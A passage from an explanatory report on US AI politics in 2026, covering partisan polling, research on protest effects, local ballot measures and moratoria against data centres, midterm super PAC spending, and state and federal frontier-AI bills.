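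The parties are further apart on how well the government has done and how serious the danger is. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026), based on a survey in February and March, 77 per cent of Democrats and 53 per cent of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. Some of that gap may exist because Republicans have a reason to defend the Trump administration's record. But the parties also differ on the technology itself. In YouGov's September poll, 53 per cent of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 29 per cent of Republicans.

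Both gaps are 24 points, but the questions differ, so comparing them cannot show whether the parties are moving apart. Political scientists have often found that voters adopt the positions of leaders they trust, so a split becomes more likely when leaders take opposite sides. Trump has publicly rejected slowing AI development, and the best-known bill to ban superintelligence comes from a democratic socialist and a progressive Democrat.

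Voters do not yet favour either party on AI. In March, voters in an NBC News poll trusted neither to handle it, according to The Washington Times (2026), and in the autumn AP-NORC still found few people who thought either had an advantage. Members of Congress have not split along party lines on most AI questions either. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) rated them from 1 (sceptic) to 5 (booster) and found the parties' averages close on safety, jobs, regulation and national security.

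Data centres were the exception, with Republicans averaging 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. After the election, the advocacy group Climate Power published a poll that gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on the subject among voters in battleground areas, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026). Climate Power wants Democrats to campaign on data centres, so the figure should be treated with some caution. But if candidates believe it, they have an incentive to turn the most popular AI grievance into a party cause, and Republican voters may start to see limits on frontier AI as part of that cause.

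### What protest does to votes and opinions

Measuring the effect of a protest is difficult because the biggest crowds gather where people already agree with the cause. The economist Andreas Madestam and three colleagues used rainfall to get around this problem in *Do Political Protests Matter?* (2013). On 15 April 2009 the Tea Party, a conservative movement against taxes and government spending, held rallies across the United States, and rain kept people away from some of them. Whether it rained that day had nothing to do with local politics, so the researchers could compare rainy places with dry ones that had been equally likely to get rain.

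Places with dry weather had larger rallies and, later, more active local groups. In the 2010 congressional elections, each additional protester added roughly seven to fourteen Republican votes. Members of Congress from districts with larger rallies also voted more conservatively. The rallies seem to have worked by creating organisers who kept recruiting for the next eighteen months.

AI groups cannot simply apply that ratio to themselves. At that ratio, the two dozen people who protested outside OpenAI in October would produce at most about 340 votes, and it is unclear which candidates would receive them. Tea Party supporters could vote for Republicans who promised what they wanted, whereas someone persuaded by an AI protest may find that neither local candidate has mentioned a pause. The hundreds of neighbouring counties behind the estimate also provide much less independent evidence than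 their number suggests, because rain falls on whole regions at once.

*Agenda Seeding* (2020), by the political scientist Omar Wasow, examines Black-led protests of the 1960s. Counties near non-violent protests moved towards the Democrats in presidential elections by 1.6 to 2.5 percentage points. Newspapers covered these protests as a matter of civil rights, especially when the police or white mobs attacked the marchers. When protesters used violence, coverage shifted to crime and disorder. Wasow used rainfall in April 1968, when riots followed the murder of Martin Luther King, to estimate the effect of violent protests on that year's presidential election. He estimated that they moved white voters towards the Republicans by 1.5 to 7.9 points, probably enough to decide the result.

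The upper estimate is five times the lower one, so the size of the backlash is very uncertain, but its direction fits the reaction to the attack on Sam Altman's home, which PauseAI and StopAI quickly condemned. The non-violent marchers Wasow studied won sympathy partly because cameras recorded the violence against them. StopAI's own blockades lacked this advantage, since there is very little to film when officers politely offer protesters another place to protest.

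An unpopular group may still help a more moderate one. Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested this radical flank effect in *Radical Flanks of Social Movements Can Increase Support for Moderate Factions* (2022). Across two online experiments, 2,772 participants read about animal rights or climate groups. They supported a moderate group more when another group in the same movement used radical tactics, such as destroying property, because the moderates looked more reasonable by comparison. A radical agenda without radical tactics did not have this effect.

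If the result carries over to AI, StopAI's demand for a permanent global ban would not make PauseAI look more moderate, but chaining OpenAI's door might. For that to happen, people have to know about both groups and be able to tell them apart. The researchers made sure of this in the experiments, but in real life many people may hear only that "AI protesters" broke the law. Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff found in *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020) that extreme actions reduce support for the movement that carries them out, so the moderates benefit only if the public does not hold them responsible.

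Social Change Lab, the British group where Cathy Rogers works, has looked for the effect outside the laboratory. In November 2022 the climate group Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25, the motorway around London. A survey of about 1,400 people before and after the disruption found that support for Friends of the Earth, a much milder organisation, rose from about 50 to 53 per cent. People who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to become more favourable to Friends of the Earth. The study had no comparison group because the whole country was exposed to the same news, so the three-point rise could have had other causes.

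In Transformer, Rogers gives the further example of Insulate Britain, which blocked major roads in 2021 to demand that the government insulate homes. The public disliked the tactic and the group later said it had failed, but Social Change Lab credits it with drawing attention to insulation, after which more moderate groups won policy changes. Such attention would be valuable for AI, which has low public salience. However, Britain's government already had insulation schemes it could expand, whereas no government has a working programme for pausing AI.

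Social Change Lab also published a report on AI advocacy in 2025. It concluded that most advocacy had been slow, led by experts and cut off from the public, and that social movements might suit a technology that develops quickly and unpredictably. That is a reasonable argument for trying protest. The group has much better evidence about climate protests than about AI protests, which have been too small for a national survey to detect.

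### Why 3.5 per cent is the wrong goal

Activists often say that a movement wins once 3.5 per cent of the population takes part. The figure comes from the political scientist Erica Chenoweth, who collected data with Maria Stephan on 323 violent and non-violent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 for *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011). Chenoweth later found that every campaign in the data whose active participation peaked at 3.5 per cent or more had succeeded. In the United States today, 3.5 per cent would be about 12 million people, roughly ten thousand times the probable turnout at the October walkout.

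All of these campaigns wanted to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or win independence. They succeeded largely when soldiers, police and officials stopped obeying orders, which is more likely when their relatives are in the crowd. A campaign for an AI law needs legislators to write and pass it, and police and officials to enforce it. Even if 12 million Americans marched for a pause, soldiers could all stay loyal and Congress could decline to vote on it.

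The 3.5 per cent figure is also an unreliable predictor of whether revolutions succeed. Very few campaigns have become that large. People also join when a government already looks likely to fall, so the size of a crowd is partly a result of success. Chenoweth has since warned against treating the figure as a law and pointed to exceptions. In Bahrain in 2011, well over 3.5 per cent of the population protested, but the monarchy survived with the help of Saudi troops.

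A campaign for a policy can succeed with far fewer people than one that fails. In 1982, a million people, about 0.4 per cent of Americans, marched for a nuclear freeze but did not get one. The British campaign against GM food mobilised a much smaller share of the population, but it could pressure supermarkets and needed only a minority of their customers to succeed.

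## Local votes and moratoria against AI data centres

A few thousand voters can decide whether an American town accepts a data centre, so opponents can win a binding limit without a national movement. They won such limits dozens of times in 2026, mostly to protect their bills, water and land, and seldom to slow AI.

### What a data centre needs from its neighbours

A data centre is a building or campus full of computers, with the equipment to power and cool them. AI companies use data centres for training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, and for inference, in which the finished model answers users. The largest proposed sites would be used for both, according to *AI Infrastructure Faces Growing Threats from Ballot Measures*. Developers describe a site's size by the electricity it can draw. One gigawatt (GW), or 1,000 megawatts (MW), is roughly the output of a large nuclear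 reactor.

A developer needs permission from several bodies, and residents can put pressure on each of them. Some developers avoid the long wait for a grid connection by building their own gas plants, but these need air permits (Thomas, 2026, *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America’s Planned Data Centers*). Developers don't legally need tax relief, but it can decide which town they choose.

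| Permission or benefit | Who usually grants it | What happened in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Zoning | Town or city council | Voters in Wilmington, Ohio, rejected the rezoning of four sites |
| Electricity supply and rates | Utility, grid operator and state regulators | Georgia voters gave Democrats control of the commission that regulates utilities |
| Air and water permits | State environmental agency | Texas and Oregon stopped issuing them to data centres for a time |
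| Tax relief | City or state | Voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, demanded a say |

### Two fights in Wisconsin

Port Washington, a city of about 13,000 people on Lake Michigan, agreed in August 2025 to a $15 billion campus for OpenAI and Oracle, according to Ballotpedia's *Voters in at least five jurisdictions will decide ballot measures*. The campus is due to open in 2028 and to use 1.3 GW of power. City leaders had offered tax incentives to attract it. Opponents could not easily undo the agreement, so they used a citizens' initiative to make the city ask voters before granting such incentives again.

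The measure passed by about two to one in April 2026. Krawczyk's *Data centers are on the ballot in 2026* described it as the industry's first test at the polls that year. It came too late to stop the campus, which was already under construction, and business groups challenged it in court. A city's voters can decide only what state law leaves to the city, so a court may strike down even a measure that passed by a large majority.

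Opponents in Janesville, in the south of the state, started earlier. General Motors ran an assembly plant there from 1919 to 2008, and the city now owns the site. In February 2026 the council was still considering a developer's proposal for an $8 billion, 800 MW campus of 11 buildings, Ballotpedia reports. A group called No Janesville Data Center proposed requiring voter approval for any project over $450 million, and its measure passed in November. The city can still have a data centre, but the developer now needs the support of a majority of voters as well as the council. As at Wyhl, opponents had more power over an unbuilt project.

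### The votes of 3 November 2026

By 11 August, voters had decided four local measures on data centres, all in favour of tighter limits, according to Ballotpedia. In one of the summer votes, in Monterey Park near Los Angeles, early results pointed to an easy win for California's first city ban on data centres, Baustin (2026) reported in *California city on track to pass ballot measure banning data centers*.

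Voters in 10 states decided 41 more data centre measures on 3 November, and the industry lost 40 of them, according to Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, reports that 77 per cent of voters sided against development and that more than half of the measures began as citizens' initiatives. The industry's one win was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review for industrial projects, including data centres.

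The 40 defeats were not 40 bans. Some measures prohibit data centres altogether, while others only tell officials what voters think.

| Kind of measure | Where voters decided on one | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Outright ban | Granville, Hubbard, Piqua, Upper Sandusky and Urbana, Ohio | No new data centres |
| Size cap | Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury, Ohio | No data centres using more than 25 MW |
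| Moratorium | Communities in Illinois | Suspends large projects for a time |
| Voter approval | Janesville, Wisconsin | Large projects need a referendum |
| Rezoning referendum | Wilmington, Ohio | Keeps land closed to industry |
| Conditions on tax relief | Perry, Ohio | Developers must limit noise and give financial guarantees |
| Advisory question | Communities in Illinois and New Jersey | No legal force |

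A cap of 25 MW still permits a data centre that uses as much electricity as about 20,000 American homes. But it excludes the sites that matter most for frontier AI, such as the Port Washington campus, which would draw 52 times that much power.

Reports of the Ohio results give different totals, mostly because they count different things. Rogelberg (2026), in *Ohio already has 125 local data center moratoriums*, lists 21 measures in 18 communities, with four in Wilmington and one in each of the others. Whalen (2026), in *Voters across the country reject data centers*, refers to 21 municipalities, apparently confusing measures with places. By Rogelberg's count, 13 of the 18 communities voted on bans or heavy restrictions. *Ohio voters reject large data centers in all 10 communities with bans* (The Blade, 2026) gives a smaller number, perhaps because it counts only the ten city and village charter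 amendments that the campaign group Conserve Ohio supported. Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, reports that all ten passed and counts 13 states with measures on the ballot instead of 10.

A charter is a city's basic law, so a later council cannot simply repeal an amendment to it. But even a secure local ban covers only one city. In Trenton, Ohio, 80 per cent voted for a ban that organisers hope will keep out an 18-building Amazon campus. The ban will probably not affect a four-building Amazon campus already under construction nearby. Ashville went further and voted to block a campus that was already under construction, which gives the developer more reason to sue.

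### State and federal moratoria

Local officials can also impose moratoria without a public vote, and more than 125 were in force in Ohio before the election. Statewide limits have been harder to win. By May 2026, lawmakers in at least 11 states had introduced bills for temporary bans, according to the Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *Data Center Fight Heads Toward Ballot* (2026). Maine's legislature passed one, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it, MultiState reports.

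Campaigners in Ohio wanted to put a 25 MW cap on data centres into the state constitution. They needed 413,487 valid signatures by 1 July and did not get onto the November ballot, so they are now aiming for 2027. They will need more signatures this time, as Kasler (2026) explains in *2026 vote will impact potential ballot issue to ban big data centers*. Ohio requires signatures equal to a tenth of the votes cast in the last election for governor, and turnout in November was a record. Voters who turned out to reject data centres in 18 communities contributed to the increase.

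Governors have moved faster than legislatures. In August, Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, began an audit of projects waiting for a grid connection, and on 21 September the state's environmental agency stopped issuing permits to data centres. On 9 October, Oregon froze air and water-discharge permits until July 2027. Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen (2026) describe both freezes in *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan*, written for the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis.

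Abbott then lost to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who had promised an "immediate moratorium on data centers" until the legislature protected Texans (Bickerton, *Texas hits brakes on data centers*, 2026). Abbott lifted his own pause on 17 November (Rystad Energy, *Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America's Data Center Pipeline*, 2026). Developers therefore have about two months to get permits before Hinojosa takes office.

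Her moratorium would exempt projects under construction and end once new laws pass. The legislature meets from 12 January to 31 May 2027, and Republicans still control the state senate by 19 seats to 12, so she needs a deal with them. Like the European governments that blocked GM crops until they got labelling rules, she is offering to let construction resume in return for regulation.

Thomas counts nine states with a governor or governor-elect who has promised or imposed a pause. The Information's *Blue Wave Could Engulf Data Center Industry* counts 12, but that total includes candidates who were only leading when the article was published. Some of these promises are vague. Amy Acton of Ohio wants a "conditional moratorium" but has not said whether she would impose it by executive order. Republicans kept both houses of the state legislature.

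Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a national moratorium on new AI data centres, but it has not become law. The midterms have not made its passage much more likely. Economists at Goldman Sachs noted that new federal rules would still need votes from both parties to pass the Senate and survive a presidential veto.

### Why voters in both parties objected

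Polls from 2026 show broad opposition to new data centres. A Gallup poll from May found that about 70 per cent of Americans opposed building data centres in their area. In a Texas exit poll, 75 per cent opposed new ones in their own community. A Bowling Green State University poll in October found that 71 per cent of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban.

Public support for local data centres seems to have fallen. In September 2025, 44 per cent of Americans would have welcomed a data centre nearby (Fortune, 2025). In a 2026 University of Massachusetts Amherst poll, only 11 per cent would support one in their community. The drop probably overstates the change in opinion, because the two pollsters asked different questions.

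Voters mostly give practical reasons for opposing data centres. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) lists electricity costs, land use and local control. Others mention water, pollution, and noise from generators and cooling systems. Jamil Davis, who knocked on doors in northern Florida for the group Black Voters Matter, told Mahoney that people brought up utility bills and data centres "almost every time".

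Republicans and Democrats share these complaints. Higher electricity bills affect both, and conservatives who would normally defend a business's right to build may also dislike a distant corporation changing their town. Some developers have had local officials sign non-disclosure agreements, and this secrecy has made the resentment worse. In rural Texas, tax breaks for data centres offended people whose schools were closing. Matthew Rodriguez, an organiser in El Paso, told Ruddock that the projects felt like "kicking rural Texas while they were down."

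Politicians in both parties have responded to local opposition. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, has criticised the spread of data centres, and Abbott froze permits before Hinojosa won. Barkin and colleagues examined 20 nominees for governor in ten large data-centre states. Nine wanted a pause and 11 wanted conditions, and each group was split about evenly between the parties.

With a local ballot measure, the many Republicans who opposed a nearby data centre could also vote against it without abandoning their party. This is an advantage over campaigns that depend on electing sympathetic candidates, but only for questions that a town or state can put on the ballot.

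### How much capacity the moratoria could delay

After the election, Goldman Sachs estimated that about 45 per cent of planned US data-centre capacity was in states where winning Democrats might tighten the rules, including 26.7 per cent in Texas. It expected short-term moratoria in these states, perhaps starting in Texas, Georgia and Michigan, according to the Chinese news service 财联社's *得州数据中心审批冻结一延再延，华尔街机构警告* (2026).

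This is a far larger share than other analysts expect a moratorium to delay.

| Source | Estimate | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs | 45 per cent of planned capacity | All plans in states where winning Democrats might tighten the rules |
| Thomas | 158.6 GW, or 41 per cent of planned capacity | All plans in nine states whose governors back a pause |
| Barkin and colleagues | 1.5 GW out of roughly 20 GW | Projects that local restrictions in force in September would delay |
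| Rystad Energy | About 3 GW | Projects that a new Texas pause would delay if it lasted until September 2027 |

Rystad expects the United States to add 121 GW of data centre capacity from 2027 to 2030, so delaying 3 GW would affect about 2.5 per cent of that. The figures differ so much because most planned capacity is either safe from a moratorium or unlikely to be built anyway. Companies have announced 300 GW for those four years, well over twice what Rystad expects them to finish. About half of the capacity planned for 2027 and 2028 is already under construction or has a roof on. Only 16 per cent of the capacity Rystad expects still needs approval.

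Rystad's figure could prove too low. Barkin and colleagues call a long Texas permit freeze the biggest risk to their forecast, because the state accounts for nearly 30 per cent of the capacity they expect the country to add in 2028. Ohio and Georgia could also impose pauses. But Goldman still expects strong growth through 2028, when another 52 GW could open, according to Business Standard's *US data centre boom through 2028 will lift power, gas demand* (2026). The bank's 45 per cent figure is not the share of AI construction that voters have stopped.

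Developers can also go elsewhere. After Hinojosa's victory, the industry's Data Center Coalition said its members would keep building, and President Trump said he would work with states that wanted the projects, according to The Dispute Index's *Hinojosa's pause on new Texas data center approvals* (2026). Moving takes time because a new site needs its own land, power and permits. Building abroad may not be easy either. Korolov (2026), in *Data center energy constraints and moratoriums are mounting*, reports moratoria in numerous jurisdictions around the world and power shortages that are delaying even more projects. Relocation is therefore likely to be slow and expensive, but a company with dozens of possible sites needs approval at only a few of them.

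### Would fewer data centres slow frontier AI?

A shortage of data centres would not necessarily reduce training. A company with less capacity than it planned could keep its next training run at full size and cut back on inference, by charging customers more or making them wait. The more of its computing a company devotes to inference, the more it could shift to training. But it could cut inference only so far, because customers' payments help fund training and companies also run their models to assist with AI research.

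Engineers also find ways to get more out of the same computers, so models could keep improving even under the fixed cap on computation that Finke discusses. A moratorium does not set such a cap, because existing data centres keep running and those under construction usually still open.

A delay could still help people who want time for safety research or a treaty. Barkin and colleagues estimate that a Texas freeze lasting until new rules took effect would hold up approvals for close to a year. But the delay would affect companies unevenly. If one company's Texas campus opens late while a rival's campus in another state opens on time, the moratorium may change which company leads without slowing the field much.

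Delay could do more if demand for data centres weakened in the meantime, as the need for the Wyhl reactor did. A project that depends on optimistic forecasts of AI revenue might then never be built. But residents cannot bring about that fall in demand, and US data-centre capacity and power demand grew by nearly 30 per cent from the start of 2026 to late November.

### Jobs, tax revenue and cheaper power

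Supporters argue that data centres bring economic growth, jobs and a larger tax base (Scott, 2026, *Clouds, Cables, and Megawatts*). Companies plan to invest up to $40 billion in AI infrastructure in Ohio by 2030. An $8 billion project is a serious offer to a city like Janesville, which lost its car plant in 2008. State officials compete for such projects. Susan Bourgeois received her first data-centre pitch 15 minutes after she was appointed to run Louisiana's economic development agency (Mathur and Sharma, 2026, *Data centers are expensive, unpopular*).

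The benefits of a data centre depend on the terms of the deal. Construction employs many people for a few years, but the finished data centre needs far fewer. Tax breaks also reduce the revenue that is supposed to justify the project. Hinojosa says these tax breaks cost Texas at least $1 billion a year. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association opposes a ban but accepts that public frustration "does not come out of nowhere".

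Developers can ease much of that frustration with concessions, and they have begun to offer them. Some now offer credits towards household electricity bills, and Amazon and Google have started to drop non-disclosure agreements. In Perry, Ohio, more than 87 per cent of voters approved a measure that sets terms for developers who want tax breaks. Rystad finds that most of the winning candidates for governor campaigned on making data centres pay their grid costs, and fewer on stopping them. Barkin and colleagues are much less worried about such conditions than about a pause, since a developer can pay for a grid upgrade or change its cooling system and keep building.

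A resident who voted against a data centre because of her electricity bill would have little reason to keep campaigning if she got cheaper power. Groups such as Irreplaceable, which recruit people through anger over bills, could lose them as soon as the companies settle. People who object to losing farmland or to having no say in the decision will be harder to satisfy with money.

Strict terms may still reduce construction. Rystad thinks tougher grid-connection rules, with long-term financial commitments, could do more lasting damage to speculative projects than temporary moratoria. But the companies building frontier AI are among the richest data-centre customers, so they can afford terms that would drive smaller developers away.

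## The 2026 US midterm elections and the bills to limit frontier AI

Towns can refuse a data centre, but realistically only state and federal lawmakers can regulate the AI models it runs. In 2026 AI companies, their investors and their critics spent more than $70 million trying to influence congressional races. The contest grew out of state bills in California and New York, whose lead sponsors were both running for the House of Representatives.

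### What the state laws require

California's legislature passed State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 in August 2024. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to keep the ability to shut such a model down, and could not have released it if it posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting that it applied only to the largest models, whether or not they were used for anything risky.

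Wiener returned in 2025 with SB 53, which Newsom signed. In New York, Assemblymember Alex Bores co-wrote the RAISE Act, which passed in June 2025 with a ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after replacing most of it with language close to SB 53. A Transformer newsletter that month summarized her changes as "Hochul guts the RAISE Act".

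| Bill | Main duties for developers | Forbids a dangerous release? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Safety plan, shutdown ability, yearly outside audit | Yes | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| SB 53 | Publish a safety plan and follow it, report incidents, protect whistleblowers | No | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act, as passed | Safety plan, incident reports, fines of up to $30 million | Yes | Rewritten before signing |
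| RAISE Act, as signed | Much like SB 53, with incident reports within 72 hours | No | Applies from January 2027 |

Neither governor would sign a ban on unsafe releases, the only part of these bills that could have kept a model off the market. The enacted laws require companies to tell the public and the state what they are doing.

### The industry's case for one national rule

A company releases the same model in every state, so the strictest state can in effect set rules for the whole country. Companies argue that 50 different sets of rules would slow development and give China an advantage (Stan, 2026, *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*). Paying lawyers in every state would also be much harder for a start-up than for Google.

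In 2026 very few states had laws on frontier AI developers, and those laws were similar, so objections that would be fair to 50 different laws had less force. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) counts three such laws. The heaviest duties in the California and New York laws apply only to companies with revenues above $500 million, so most start-ups are exempt from them.

The first attempt at preemption also offered no federal rules in exchange for the state laws. It would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years, and in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. But an executive order cannot repeal state laws, so the industry still needed Congress to override them.

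The White House pressed state legislators too. In Utah, a frontier AI bill by the Republican Doug Fiefia died in the state senate after the administration sent a letter opposing it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia then unseated a state senator and will join that chamber. Voters may have had other reasons for choosing him, but defying the White House on AI evidently did not prevent him from winning.

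### Who paid for the campaigns

Most of the money went through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. Leading the Future, a super PAC that supports light regulation and a national law that would override state laws, launched in August 2025 with around $100 million. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, together gave another $25 million.

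Leading the Future followed the example of Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent tens of millions of dollars on the 2024 elections. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) explains that the method is to build a huge fund, punish candidates who favour regulation and reward friendly ones in both parties. If it works, other politicians drop the subject before the group has to spend anything on them.

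Public First started a few months later to oppose Leading the Future. It believes advanced AI could be catastrophic and wants bipartisan support for binding rules on frontier companies. Anthropic has given $40 million to Public First's nonprofit arm, Public First Action, and Dario Amodei gave the network $1 million of his own money. Each network runs one super PAC for Democrats and another for Republicans.

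Two other groups approached AI from the left. AI-industry employees and unions of teachers and professors fund Guardrails Alliance. Rob Flaherty, who worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 presidential campaign, leads Tomorrow Together with Karthik Ganapathy. Gage says these groups object more to who controls AI than to the technology itself. They want politicians to see the industry's money as a liability, and they focus on defeating candidates.

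### Why the totals differ

AI super PACs had spent $72.3 million by 6 November, according to Transformer's campaign finance tracker. Groups that wanted stricter rules had spent $44.4 million of this, and the industry's side had spent $27.9 million. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that another tracker, run by the writer Molly White, put the total at $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats.

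| Figure | Source | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| $50.7 million | Sledge | Leading the Future and Public First, primaries only |
| $72.3 million | Transformer | AI super PACs' reported spending for or against candidates |
| $79 million | White, cited by Stan | AI super PACs in 68 races for Congress |
| Over $100 million | Leading the Future | Money it had raised by June |
| Hundreds of millions | CNBC, cited by Stan | Election spending across the AI sector |

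The two trackers probably differ because they include different groups and update at different times. Totals can differ even for a single race. In South Carolina's Senate contest, federal filings showed $3.2 million from Leading the Future's network, while press reports gave $4.8 million.

The larger figures mostly describe either money raised or money spent on things other than candidates. Leading the Future had raised over $100 million by June, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), and finished the campaign with just over $20 million. It therefore spent about $80 million, yet the tracker attributes only $27.9 million to the whole pro-industry side. The rest may have paid for staff, polling, state races or advertisements about AI that named no candidate. Comparing one side's fundraising with the other's spending is very misleading, because the industry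 raised a great deal but spent less on candidates than its opponents did.

### The primaries: Bores and Wiener

Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun* reported that Bores and Wiener announced their campaigns for Congress in the same week, more than a year before the election. Bores ran in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th District, in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. By Sledge's slightly lower count, the two networks spent a combined $21.3 million for and against Bores, 42 per cent of their primary spending.

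Bores lost in June, although he had nearly twice as much AI money behind him as against him. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future kept a lawmaker it disliked out of Congress without electing one who shared its views. It may still have frightened other politicians who were thinking of writing a state AI law, but that effect is nearly impossible to measure. Axios reported that the industry's spending had also made AI more visible to voters, which companies hoping to avoid regulation are unlikely to want.

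Wiener was more successful. California puts all candidates into one primary and sends the top two to the November ballot, whatever their party. Wiener advanced from the primary and, with Public First's backing, won a seat in San Francisco.

After the New York primary, the networks became much more cautious. In late October Sledge found that only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. Giving to a candidate who is certain to win cannot change the result, but it may get the donor a hearing afterwards. Sledge attributes the caution to the groups realising how unpopular AI had become. Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

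### Did the money decide anything in November?

Democrats won both houses of Congress and flipped more than 40 House seats. Gage compiled the results below, which leave out Leading the Future's wins in safe seats.

| Race | Candidate and AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Darline Graham (Republican), backed by Leading the Future | Lost |
| Montana 1st | Aaron Flint (Republican), backed by Leading the Future, opposed by Guardrails Alliance | Lost |
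| North Carolina 1st | Laurie Buckhout (Republican), backed by Leading the Future, opposed by Guardrails Alliance | Lost |
| Florida 25th | Jared Moskowitz (Democrat), backed by Leading the Future | Won |
| Florida 25th | Scott Singer (Republican), backed by Public First | Lost |
| California 11th, Colorado 8th, Ohio 7th, Pennsylvania 7th | Wiener, Manny Rutinel, Brian Poindexter and Bob Brooks (Democrats), backed by Public First | All won |
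| Alabama 2nd, Texas 9th, Texas 35th | Rhett Marques, Alex Mealer and Carlos De La Cruz (Republicans), backed by Public First | All lost |
| Nebraska, Senate | Pete Ricketts (Republican), backed by Public First | Won |
| Iowa, Maine and Michigan, Senate | Ashley Hinson, Susan Collins and Mike Rogers (Republicans), backed by Alliance for a Better Future, a pro-AI group | All lost |

All five Democrats in the table won, and ten of the 11 Republicans lost, so a candidate's party predicts the result far better than which side of the AI debate paid for the advertising. The clearest example is Florida's 25th District, where the industry's network backed the Democrat, who won, and the other network backed his opponent.

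Tomorrow Together opposed six candidates and Guardrails Alliance opposed five, and all of them lost. They were ten people in total, because both groups opposed Senator Jon Husted of Ohio. Nine of the ten were Republicans in a year when many Republicans lost. The tenth, Jimmy Gomez, was a Los Angeles Democrat, so a national swing toward his party cannot explain his defeat. But this one case is not enough to establish that Guardrails Alliance caused it. A better test would compare the ten with candidates in similar seats where no AI group spent money.

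Both networks claimed some encouragement from the results. Public First called them "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", while Leading the Future said that "2028 will show who actually cares". Leading the Future may simply be presenting a bad result favorably, but it still has more than $20 million to spend.

Independent analyses were more cautious. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) concluded that anger about data centres had helped Democrats and that pro-AI groups had struggled to turn their spending into victories. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Transformer, 2026) judged that AI did not seem to have decided votes except in some local races and ballot measures. It also found that industry groups had done badly, that pro-safety groups had done well, and that strong AI legislation had become much more likely.

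Transformer is probably right about legislation, because the new majority is friendlier to regulation regardless of why it won. Its verdict on the groups needs qualifying, because the Democrats backed by Public First won but most of the Republicans it backed lost. The network had hoped to build support in both parties and now has far more allies among Democrats. West Germany's Greens could enter parliament with about 5 per cent of the national vote, but American campaigners have no such route and must find allies within the two large parties. If those allies are nearly all Democrats, a Republican victory in 2028 could undo much of what campaigners win.

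### When an AI developer pays for the campaign for AI rules

Anthropic and its competitors would all have to obey the rules that Public First promotes. Critics suspect that a leading company supports regulation because it can afford to comply and smaller rivals cannot. Leading the Future's backers make this argument when they say regulation protects established firms.

The California and New York laws give limited support to that suspicion, because they put the heaviest duties on the largest companies, including Anthropic. A more plausible worry is that Anthropic will support only rules it finds tolerable. In 2024 it asked California's legislators to weaken SB 1047 so that the state could not penalise a company for poor safety practices before a disaster. The legislators largely agreed, and Anthropic then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Public First wants binding rules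 but is not campaigning for a pause or a ban on superintelligence, either of which would stop much of Anthropic's work.

Anthropic's allies do not always favour what is convenient for the industry. Brad Carson, who speaks for Public First, also runs Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which criticised the FRONTIER Act for letting companies decide whether to release dangerous models. A stricter rule would also apply to Anthropic.

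Anthropic has said that campaigns may not spend its gifts on elections. The gifts can still help candidates indirectly, because if Anthropic pays for Public First's policy work, the network can ask other donors to focus their giving on candidates. Amodei and some Anthropic researchers also gave directly to the super PACs.

Leading the Future's donors have an equally direct interest in avoiding rules, so both sides have a conflict of interest, but it matters more to a movement that asks the public to distrust AI companies. Guardrails Alliance wants to make the industry's money a political liability, and if voters apply that principle consistently, they will distrust Public First too. They might also notice that Guardrails Alliance takes donations from people who work in AI. Employees giving their own money differs from a company giving $40 million, but opponents may omit that distinction from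 their advertisements.

### Two federal bills, clause by clause

The newly elected members will inherit two very different approaches to frontier AI. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. It relies on transparency, outside checks and a power to stop dangerous models in an emergency. Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September.

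| Clause | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | FRONTIER Act, July text |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | 10²⁵ training operations or more; superintelligence of any size | More than 10²⁶ training operations |
| Permanent ban | Superintelligence | None |
| Pause | All advanced AI development, until a new department sets rules | One developer's model at a time, in an emergency |
| Approval | Plans before development, approval before release | None needed; developers register and publish reports |
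| Regulator | New Department of Artificial Intelligence | New Under Secretary of Commerce and licensed private assessors |
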